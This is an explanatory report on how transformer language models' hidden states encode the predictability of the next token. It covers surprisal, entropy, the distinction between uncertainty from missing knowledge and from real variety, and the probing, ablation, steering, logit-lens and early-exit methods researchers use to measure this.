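# How language models' hidden states encode the predictability of the next token

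## What does it mean for a hidden state to encode how predictable the next token is?

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. To generate text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, splits "don't" into the tokens "don" and "'t". Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) give this example in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, where they argue that researchers should choose their unit deliberately; this report uses the token.

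Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. To predict the next token, a transformer computes a hidden state, which is a vector (a long list of numbers), for every position in the text. Experiments can test whether the hidden state carries information about how predictable the next token is, how surprising the last one was, or how likely the prediction is to be wrong. But they first need a definition of "carry", because under the loosest one, the hidden states of practically every transformer carry this information.

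### From tokens to probabilities

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the standard architecture. The model first looks up a vector for each token in a table, the embedding matrix. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Each layer has an attention block and a feedforward block. The attention block at a given position computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of information from their hidden states, and adds the result to the hidden state at its own position. The feedforward block works on one position at a time: it multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and again adds the result. So for each layer

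new state = old state + attention output + feedforward output

Each block adds its output to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream, so they also call hidden states "residual stream activations". Because attention in these models uses only the current and earlier positions, the hidden state at position *t* depends only on tokens 1 to *t*.

After the last layer comes the readout. LayerNorm, a step that rescales a hidden state to a standard size, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. (Many recent models use a variant that skips the subtraction.) The unembedding, a matrix with one set of weights per vocabulary item, turns the rescaled state into one score per token, the logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, so that they become positive numbers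 that sum to 1. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes all of this in one line, which in slightly simplified notation is

q = softmax(W · LN(h))

where h is the final hidden state, LN is LayerNorm, W is the unembedding and q is the output distribution, the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### Surprisal, loss and entropy

The surprisal of a token x is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

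surprisal(x) = −log₂ q(x)

A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a token that is certain has 0 bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) defines a word's surprisal as conditional on the hidden state just before the word, and notes that it equals the word's contribution to the loss that training minimizes.

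The measure comes from the study of human reading. Hale (2001) and Levy (2008) proposed that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. According to *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026), Hale showed that surprisal equals the degree to which a new word rules out sentence structures that were still possible, and Levy showed that it equals the size of the change in the reader's beliefs about the structure. Surprisal from language models generally tracks reading times on ordinary prose. On sentences that initially mislead the reader about their structure, such as "the horse raced past the barn fell", it has accounted for only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown, although Yoshida and colleagues got much closer by fine-tuning GPT-2 on such sentences. Because what is hard for a model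 can differ from what is hard for a person, this report considers only predictability for the model.

Surprisal belongs to a token that has arrived. Output entropy belongs to the prediction, before anything has arrived. It is the average surprisal that would result if the next token came from the model's own distribution:

H(q) = −Σ q(x) log₂ q(x)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. A cruder summary of the same distribution is output confidence, the probability of the single most likely token. Real text, however, does not come from the model's distribution. If p is the true distribution of next tokens after this particular beginning, the average loss is the cross-entropy,

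H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution p. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting q instead of p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

Suppose the model gives four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and weighting these by the model's probabilities gives an output entropy of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. Now suppose that all four are in truth equally likely. The average loss is then (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits. A perfect model would give each token 1/4 and pay 2 bits every time, so 2 bits of the loss reflect real variety in the text and 0.25 bits are the model's error. The same output distribution can meet quite different truths:

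| What is true of the next token | Output entropy | Real variety, H(p) | Model error, KL(p‖q) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities are correct | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| All four tokens are equally likely | 1.75 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| The model's favourite always comes | 1.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All values are in bits. When the possible next tokens are in fact equally likely, the model is overconfident, and its entropy understates its average loss by half a bit. When the token it rates most likely always comes next, the model is underconfident, and its entropy overstates the loss by three quarters of a bit. The entropy column alone does not distinguish the three cases.

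### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

When a model reads "Vänern is the largest lake in", it computes a hidden state at the last token, "in". The output entropy at this position measures how spread out the model's next-token prediction is. It is low if nearly all the probability is on "Sweden".

Input surprisal, by contrast, is the surprisal of "in" itself under the prediction the model made one position earlier, at "lake". After "the largest lake", the word "in" is hardly surprising, regardless of what the model knows about Swedish geography. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), a study of how chat models process their own text, separately defines the entropy of the coming prediction, the entropy of the distribution from which the last token came, the surprisal of that token, and the difference between the last two, called excess surprise. Excess surprise is useful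 because a token with 5 bits of surprisal is ordinary after a prediction with 5 bits of entropy but very odd after one with 0.1 bits.

The loss on the next token depends on what that token is, and the hidden state is computed before it appears. Two documents may share the beginning about Vänern and continue with "Sweden" in one case and "the" (as in "the European Union") in the other. The hidden state at "in" is identical in both, but the losses differ, so no method can recover the loss itself from the state. At best, a method can recover the average loss over possible continuations, which is the cross-entropy above. In the example with four equally likely tokens, a perfect predictor using the state would predict 2.25 bits every time, while the actual losses would have a standard deviation of about 0.83 bits around that figure. This limits how accurately hidden states can predict the loss,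 and the limit is lower where the text is more varied.

Most people who ask whether a model "knows that it does not know" are asking about the gap between the model's distribution and the true distribution, p. This gap is harder to measure than output entropy or surprisal. Output entropy can be computed from the model's output alone, and surprisal also requires the document's next token. The gap depends on p, which is unknown and can't be estimated by counting continuations, because most beginnings longer than a few words occur only once.

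Output entropy and loss also tend to rise and fall together, because a model with reasonably accurate probabilities has a loss that is, on average, about equal to its entropy. A feature of the hidden state that correlates with the loss may therefore track only entropy.

### Missing knowledge and real variety

The 0.25 bits and the 2 bits in the example correspond to the standard distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so a better model would not have it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains for any model, because it comes from real variety in what could come next. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no amount of context or training data yields a better prediction than 50%. The lake example comes from *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable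 with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024). Uncertainty after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is epistemic, since there is essentially one right answer. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, and even a model with perfect knowledge of Sweden would have to spread its probability over them.

As the table of truths suggests, the entropy of one output distribution cannot distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes the same point about per-token entropy in general. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Bayesian statistics separates them by considering a distribution over possible parameter settings instead of a single model. Total entropy then splits into the average entropy within each setting (aleatoric) and the disagreement between settings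 (epistemic). If half of the plausible settings give "Sweden" a probability of 1 and the other half give "Norway" a probability of 1, their averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it epistemic. If every setting gives each of the two words a probability of one half, the entropy is again 1 bit, but all of it is aleatoric. A large language model has only one parameter setting, however, and approximating the distribution over billions of parameters is rarely practical. Ahdritz and colleagues instead use a much larger model as a proxy for the truth.

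Liang and colleagues cite Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2021), who hold that the two kinds of uncertainty are defined only relative to a setting, including the predictor's input, so the boundary between them can shift. Two classes may overlap when one feature is available and separate cleanly once a second is added. In text, added context can have the same effect: a character's name in a novel may be unpredictable from the previous sentence but certain from the previous chapter. So "real variety" always means variety given the text in the model's context.

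### Why one answer is trivial

The final hidden state determines the output distribution through the readout formula, and the distribution determines its entropy. The output entropy can therefore be computed exactly from the final state and the readout weights in every transformer, even an untrained one with random weights. A common experiment trains a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts some quantity from frozen hidden states. If a probe recovers the entropy from the last layer, it confirms a fact about the architecture. The format of the encoding is still an open question there, and a linear probe may not do well because softmax and the logarithm are nonlinear.

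*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely lead to different final states at the last position. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions form a set of parameter values with probability zero, and ordinary training never moves a model into that set. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and does not cover deliberate coarsening of the numbers, such as quantization. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same state. It is therefore trivial that this one vector contains information about predictability, because it identifies the whole text up to its position and with it everything that could be computed from the text, including the output entropy, the surprisal of each earlier token, and the number of times the letter "e" has occurred.

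If "encode" means only that the information is present, a hidden state encodes everything and the word is useless. Information can also be present but hard to extract. The algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built to reconstruct a prompt needs the hidden states at every position. Recovery from the last one alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to computation, since a unique answer exists. Liang and colleagues distinguish information that is available in a state from information that a given family of readers can use. For experiments, a quantity is decodable when a simple reader, such as a linear probe, recovers it on text it was not trained on. Results depend on how simple the researcher requires the reader to be.

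### What is not trivial

The architecture does not determine whether earlier layers carry the difficulty of the next token in a readable form. In the embedding, before any layer has run, the state reflects only the current token and perhaps its position. Even this gives some indication of difficulty, because models often have high entropy after a full stop, as Ahdritz and colleagues note. The layers must compute anything more, and they could leave that until the very end. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) applied the final readout to the intermediate layers of three small models. In two of them, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (which fills in masked words and does not read strictly left to right), the probability of the known next word changed sharply between the second-to-last layer and the last. Either the earlier states lack the finished prediction or they hold it in a form that the final readout does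 not pick up, and this method cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

It is also an open question whether the hidden state holds more information than the output distribution. The architecture makes this possible, because some information in the final hidden state could be lost before the output. LayerNorm cancels the state's overall length, so doubling every entry leaves the output distribution practically unchanged. The original version of LayerNorm also removes the mean of the entries, and the softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits. Liang and colleagues list these losses and point out that they matter only if the quantity of interest depends on what is lost. (Some components use the cancelled length to adjust the model's confidence.) A probe may also outperform output entropy without finding anything that the full distribution lacks, because entropy compresses tens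 of thousands of probabilities into one number.

Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to tell right answers to trivia questions from wrong ones, first using features of the token probabilities alone and then adding features of the hidden states. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. On TriviaQA, adding the hidden-state features raised AUROC from 0.884 to 0.908 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.894 to 0.899 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These gains are real but small, and they concern the correctness of whole answers rather than the loss on a single token.

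To estimate how surprising the token at position *t* was, a model can use the token itself and, through attention, the states at position *t* − 1, where it formed its prediction. But attention in each layer reads the output of the layer below, so no later position can read the final-layer state of an earlier one, which holds the finished prediction. The model has to use an unfinished version of that prediction or estimate the surprisal afresh. Training rewards only the prediction of coming tokens, so the hidden state would keep a record of past surprise if it helped with that.

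### Decodable and used

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about how predictable the next token is, but not whether the model's later computation depends on that information. Testing this requires changing the information and observing whether the later computation changes. A common way to do this is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model runs.

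G. and Lindsey did this with entropy and input surprisal in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model with 80 layers. They sorted hidden states into bins by the value of each quantity and averaged the states within each bin. For both quantities, the averages lay along an orderly curve, so both were easy to decode. They then pushed hidden states towards the average of one bin or another and measured the entropy of the output. The entropy bins ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats, but steering across that whole range moved the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat contexts and 0.06 in web text. Steering along the curve for input surprisal shifted the output entropy by roughly as much as it differed between the bins. The model therefore seems to use its encoding of input surprisal, rather than its encoding of entropy, to help set the output entropy.

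The comparison is imperfect because the two interventions differed. For entropy, G. and Lindsey steered layers 4 to 20 at 1.5 times the distance from the overall average to the bin, in eight chat contexts and eight passages of web text. For surprise, they steered layers 0 to 39 at 0.5 times that distance. The entropy test would therefore have missed a direction that matters only from layer 21 onwards. Close to the output, an effect is again trivial, because a large enough change to the final hidden state, in a direction that the unembedding reads, alters the output entropy by construction. Whether the network uses the direction is an open question only for the layers in between, where the network still has computation left to do.

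## How is this information measured, and what can each method show?

Researchers must find a direction before they can steer a model along it. Most studies look for one with a linear probe, and many stop after showing that a quantity can be decoded from the hidden states. Ablation, steering and mediation analysis test whether the model uses that quantity.

### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of a hidden state:

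ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, ŷ is the estimate, and w and b are weights that the researcher fits on examples while the language model stays frozen. If the target y is a number, such as the loss, least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of (y − ŷ)². If the target is yes or no, such as whether the loss exceeds some threshold, logistic regression turns the weighted sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z), and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most likely. Moving the hidden state in the direction of w raises the estimate fastest.

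For numerical targets, the score on fresh text is usually R², the share of the target's variance that the probe accounts for. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) fits least-squares probes on 1,000 token positions and scores them on 4,000 others. The prompts come from small random processes, and the target is the belief state, the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the process's hidden conditions. For one process, the belief state and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe that finds one also finds the other, and no amount of data can show which of them the model represents. Entropy, confidence and loss are strongly correlated, which creates a milder version of the same problem.

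A low score can also mislead, because the probe may have had too little training data. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict whether a token's loss is higher than the model's confidence would suggest. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose hidden states have 896 entries, the result stayed near the detection threshold with fewer than about 400,000 training tokens and became clear above about 540,000. Repeated runs on too little data still gave similar results, so narrow error bars did not mean there was enough data.

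### Binned averages and simple statistics

G. and Lindsey used binned averages, which require fewer assumptions about the shape of the relationship. They put the same number of states in each bin and binned by entropy, input surprisal, and related quantities one step away, such as the entropy of the model's following prediction and the surprisal of the token before last. Averaging cancels random variation within a bin, and the averages can reveal a curve that a single probe direction would flatten into a line. But the averages can be perfectly ordered even when individual states overlap so much that a single state provides little information about its own token. And if the high-entropy bin contains many full stops, its average partly reflects the average state for full stops.

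The simplest method is to correlate one statistic of the hidden states with the loss, without training a probe. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, treat the 1,024 hidden states of a prompt as a cloud of points and estimate its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the cloud extends. They correlate the logarithm of this dimension with each prompt's average surprisal, over 2,244 prompts. Each prompt gives only one data point, so this method can show that hard-to-predict prompts have differently shaped clouds, but not that a single state encodes how predictable its next token is.

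Such studies report Pearson's or Spearman's correlation. Pearson's is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's applies the same formula to the quantities' ranks, so it also captures relationships that are consistently increasing or decreasing but not linear.

### When the correlation comes from output confidence

Suppose that a probe gives eight tokens the scores below. A higher score means that the probe expects a higher loss.

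| Output confidence | Probe scores | Losses in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 3, 1, 3 |
| 1/32 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 7, 5, 7 |

The probe's score has a correlation of 0.8 with loss over all eight tokens, but zero within each row. In one row, the tokens with the lower score have losses of 1 and 3 bits, and so do the tokens with the higher score. In the other row, both pairs have losses of 5 and 7 bits. The score only separates the two rows, which the output confidence already does.

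Partial correlation exposes this. For score s, loss ℓ and confidence c,

r(s, ℓ | c) = [r(s, ℓ) − r(s, c) · r(ℓ, c)] / √[(1 − r(s, c)²)(1 − r(ℓ, c)²)]

In the example, score and loss each have a correlation of about −0.894 with confidence. The product of these two correlations is 0.8, so the numerator is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. With several controls, researchers use regression to predict the score and the loss separately from all of them, then correlate what the two regressions leave unexplained. Carmichael applies this method to ranks, with output confidence and the length of the hidden state as controls, and finds that controlling for confidence removes an average of 60% of the raw correlation in 14 models.

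The form of the control also affects the result. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), one association was −0.026 with a linear control for the models' capability, −0.110 with a quadratic control and −0.143 with a rank-based control. A partial correlation removes only the influences the researcher includes, and only in the form the regression allows. To control for confidence, researchers can instead compare tokens within narrow bands of output entropy.

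### Tokens, punctuation, frequency and position

The current token alone partly indicates how predictable the next one is. For example, few continuations are likely after "United", while thousands are likely after "the". A probe can therefore predict the loss by identifying the current token and returning the average loss that follows it. To guard against this, Ahdritz and colleagues train the same probe on the initial embedding, which shows how well it can do from the token alone. They also filter their data so that each token precedes examples of both classes equally often. Filtering is the stronger control because identifying the token then no longer helps the probe. It also controls for punctuation, where the effect can be especially large because, for instance, entropy is high after a full stop. If there is too little data to balance the classes for each token, researchers can analyse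 punctuation separately.

Matching on the token also equalizes its frequency in the language. For tokens too rare to match, researchers can add log frequency as another control in the partial correlation. A probe that predicts which token will come should be compared with a unigram baseline, which uses only how common each token is. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes for the token eight places ahead were not clearly better than this baseline at any layer of three models. Viswanathan and colleagues instead hold frequency fixed by shuffling the tokens within a prompt. The intrinsic dimension peaked higher after shuffling, and token frequency cannot explain the rise because the shuffled prompt contains the same tokens.

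Losses tend to be high at the start of a document, where the model has little context, so a probe can predict some of the loss from position alone. The same problem arises in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which uses probes to predict success on a task, because success rates differed between positions. Its control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between states and labels. All 50 probes at the reported layers beat this control. Prompt length can also inflate a probe's results. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts from the last state of a prompt whether the model's program will pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, but prompt length alone reaches 0.657. One of its checks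 therefore removes the linear effect of length from each of the state's 2,560 entries before fitting the probe.

### Baselines for the probe itself

A probe with thousands of weights can find patterns in noise. To measure this effect, researchers shuffle the labels across examples and retrain the probe. On GPT-2, Carmichael's probe had a partial correlation of 0.292 with the loss, while ten probes with shuffled labels averaged 0.014. To check whether almost any direction in the hidden states would correlate with the loss, researchers test a probe with random weights. It usually scores near zero, but on the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) it reached 0.078, against 0.301 for the trained probe. Researchers can also randomize the language model instead of the probe. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reports that probes recover significant information even from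 a randomized model's features, so a trained model's score means little without this comparison.

A control task tests whether a probe has memorized facts about particular words. Shuffled labels cannot show this, because shuffling leaves nothing about a word that carries over to the test text. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method. For part-of-speech tagging, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and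 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does, as ELMo's second layer had slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6%) but higher selectivity (31.4). For surprisal, a comparable control would give each token in the vocabulary a fixed random loss.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is just to memorize each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes were given a random model's hidden states, so it depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. Low selectivity may therefore mean only that words are very easy to identify from the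 hidden states. Balancing the data by token avoids this problem because it changes the probe's task instead of subtracting the control-task score.

### Ablation, and why a good probe does not show use

Even if a probe passes all these controls, that does not show that the model uses the information, because, as Belinkov points out, the researcher trains the probe separately from the model. He cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states.

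Ablation tests for use by taking the information away. A researcher can replace the activity of a whole component with its average, or remove a single direction from the hidden state. For a direction u of length 1 and an average state h̄, the ablated state is

h′ = h − [u · (h − h̄)] u

which sets the state's value along u to the average and leaves everything else alone. If predictions get worse, they depended on something in that direction.

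Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this logic to BERT, a model that fills in masked words. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Before the removal, a probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Yet removing this information from the last layer did not make BERT's word predictions less accurate (94.2% after removal, 94.0% before). BERT could see the words in that test. When the words were masked, accuracy fell slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which this test cannot rule out because it removed the information only from the last layer.

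Their other results show why ablation needs its own control. Removing grammatical relations between words took out 738 of the state's 768 dimensions and cut accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also cut it to 12.3%. Removing detailed parts of speech cut accuracy to 12.3%, compared with 56.5% for random directions, which is better evidence that the model uses the information. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to show that probe accuracy and use by the model are unrelated in general, and *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* offers evidence that they are related. It argues that training favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In its controlled experiments, the directions easiest to read were also the most effective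 for steering.

### Steering, and what a failure means

With a direction v and a strength α, the steered state is

h′ = h + αv

Adding any large vector to the hidden state may disturb the output, so the natural control is a random vector of the same length. A clear effect that grows with α shows that later layers respond to the direction, but they may not do so in ordinary text, since the addition may produce hidden states that no text would produce.

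A null result is harder to interpret. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models with directions that distinguished right from wrong answers to trivia questions. They steered at one layer and one position, at six strengths, and corrected none of the wrong answers. They conclude that either the direction merely accompanies errors or this kind of steering was too crude, and their experiment cannot distinguish the two. A third possibility is that a direction might represent doubt, which the model might use to lower its confidence. Changing the amount of doubt cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, so a test that counts only correct answers would miss that use.

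Steering along a probe's direction can fail even when the model uses the quantity the probe predicts. Suppose a state has two entries, where the first holds the surprisal plus an unrelated number n and the second holds n alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). If the next layer adds the two entries, its result depends on the surprisal, but steering along (1, −1) doesn't change the sum because it raises one entry and lowers the other by the same amount. The difference between the average states for high and low surprisal points along (1, 0), and steering in that direction does change the sum. Steering can also fail because other components have already read the information, or because the state holds a second copy elsewhere. And if the average states for different levels of surprisal lie on a curve, steering in a straight line may move the state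 off it.

### Mediation analysis

In mediation analysis, researchers change the text and measure how much of the effect passes through each path in the model. Vig and colleagues (2020) intervened on inputs and on individual neurons, an approach that Elazar and colleagues contrast with their own. To study surprisal, one could replace an expected last token with a surprising one. If the output entropy is 2 bits after the expected token and 3 bits after the surprising one, the total effect is 1 bit.

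To measure the indirect effect, which passes through the surprisal direction, researchers run the version with the expected token but set that direction to its value from the surprising version. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.6 bits, the indirect effect is 0.6 bits. To measure the direct effect, which takes all other paths, they run the surprising version with the direction held at its value from the expected one. If the entropy is 2.3 bits, the direct effect is 0.3 bits. The two effects may not add up to the total effect, because the layers are nonlinear and the paths can interact.

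This method uses a value that the model produced, rather than an arbitrary push, to estimate how much of an ordinary change in the output passes through the encoding. The estimate still depends on having the right direction. If that direction also encodes the identity of the last token, which differs between the two versions, the indirect effect includes the influence of that token difference too.

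## At which layers does the difficulty of the next token become readable?

A rough difference between easy and hard tokens is visible from the first layers, but in many models the output distribution reaches its final form only near the last layer. Most of the evidence for this comes from applying the model's own readout to a hidden state from a middle layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

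### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in a 2020 post about GPT-2. The final hidden state is the state at layer ℓ plus everything that the later layers add to it. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, put it:

q_ℓ = softmax(W · LN(h_ℓ))

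This gives a full probability distribution at every layer, and so an entropy H(q_ℓ) and a surprisal −log₂ q_ℓ(x) for the token x that comes next. At the last layer these are the model's actual output entropy and loss. Suppose that a model with 32 layers reads "Vänern is the largest lake in" and that the lens gives these probabilities:

| Layer | "Sweden" | "Norway" | "Europe" | "the" | Entropy (bits) | Surprisal of "Sweden" (bits) |
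|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 24 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 32 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy stays at 1.75 bits through layer 24 while the surprisal falls steadily, because probability moves from wrong tokens to the right one without becoming more concentrated. The most likely token stays the same from layer 24 on, but its probability still doubles.

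The logit lens only works if hidden states have roughly the same format in the middle of the network as at the end, and in some models they don't. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the token the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. Its distribution, averaged over many positions, differed from the final layer's by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits.

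### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues therefore put a learned correction in front of the readout. Each layer gets its own matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ:

q_ℓ = softmax(W · LN(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training the tuned lens leaves the model frozen and adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimize the average KL divergence from the final output distribution to q_ℓ. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the actual next token, training does not push the lens to learn information about the text that the model's prediction doesn't reflect. The tuned lens had lower average surprisal than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and was much less biased.

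The tuned lens is a trained probe, so it could rely on information that the model doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the hidden-state directions that most influence the lens's output, then ablated each one in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model's output had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little influence on the model.

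Even an ideal tuned lens would not show how hard the next token is. The distribution that minimizes the average KL divergence is the average of all the final distributions that are still possible given what the lens can read. Suppose a middle state is equally compatible with the model ending up certain of "Sweden" or certain of "Norway". The lens then has an entropy of 1 bit, although the final entropy is 0 either way. The lens entropy therefore combines the difficulty of the token with uncertainty that later layers will resolve. A probe trained on the final entropy could in principle separate the two, by predicting that the model will be certain before the state indicates which token it will choose.

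### Easy and hard tokens through the layers

*surprisal is Not a Theory* compares GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa on 3,085 sentence beginnings that people had completed, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". It groups the completions by the share of people who gave them and uses the logit lens to track each group's probabilities through the layers. In all three models, the most common completions already had the highest probabilities at the first layer, and the rarest had the lowest. The probabilities then rose gradually from layer to layer in Pythia, but jumped late in GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

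Word frequency may explain much of the order at the first layer, since a word that many people choose is often a common word. Before its last layer, GPT-2's top predictions are mostly very frequent words. For a sentence about Easter Island's ecosystem, its predictions at layer 9 included "the", "a", "an" and "its". A frequent next token can therefore have low surprisal in early layers even if the model has extracted little information from the sentence. Pythia's predictions at layer 2 for the same sentence were mostly strings of brackets and other symbols. The logit lens probably gives such odd results in Pythia's early layers because Pythia has separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, whereas GPT-2 and RoBERTa each use one matrix for both.

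Entropy by layer also depends heavily on the model. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to compute it for 12 models with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. In GPT models, the average entropy starts high and gradually falls. In Llama models, it starts low, rises to a long plateau and falls again towards the end. Small and large models in the same family have similar profiles when depth is measured as a fraction of the total. The low entropy in Llama's first layers more likely reflects the format problem that Belrose and colleagues described than easy tokens, since the model has barely combined any context by then. The same lens entropy can therefore mean different things in different families.

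Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as the model adding candidates for the next token and a fall as the model discarding them. Consistent with this, the number of tokens needed to cover 60% of the probability rises and falls with entropy (Spearman correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 in four models). They also had models answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark while skipping the layers with the largest rises or the largest falls. In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping the layers with the largest rises also reduced accuracy more than skipping those with the largest falls, but the reverse was true for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. Their baseline skipped random layers, which does not control for a layer's position in the model. If the largest rise in Llama usually occurs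 at the same early layer, that layer may be indispensable for reasons unrelated to entropy.

Belrose and colleagues give the most direct evidence linking depth to difficulty. They define prediction depth as the number of layers after which the model's top answer stops changing, and compare it with how late in training the model settled on its answer to the same question. For Pythia 12B, with 143 saved checkpoints, the two correlated positively on all eleven tasks reported, from 0.156 to 0.660, so questions that took longer to learn also tended to need more layers. With the logit lens, the correlation was weaker on eight of the eleven tasks and negative on two.

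This measure of difficulty, the order in which a model learns the answers to benchmark questions, may differ from the loss on tokens in ordinary text. A settled answer may also be wrong. On LogiQA, where the correlation was 0.498, only 21.4% of the final answers were right. Later layers can also make answers worse. When a prompt contained examples with incorrect answers, three of the models that Belrose and colleagues tested were most accurate at an early layer and fell to chance at the last.

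### Early exit as a test

Prediction depth can only be computed after all the layers have run, but an early-exit system needs the same information sooner. It stops at a middle layer and outputs a token when the hidden state indicates that the remaining layers are unnecessary. If this works, the hidden state at that layer must contain usable information about whether the prediction is finished.

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, compute a confidence score after each layer and skip the remaining layers once it passes a threshold. They tried three scores: the gap between the two highest token probabilities at that layer, the cosine similarity between the current state and the previous layer's, and the output of a linear probe on the hidden state. The probe is trained to predict whether stopping at that layer would give the same token as the full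 model. They report speedups of up to three times.

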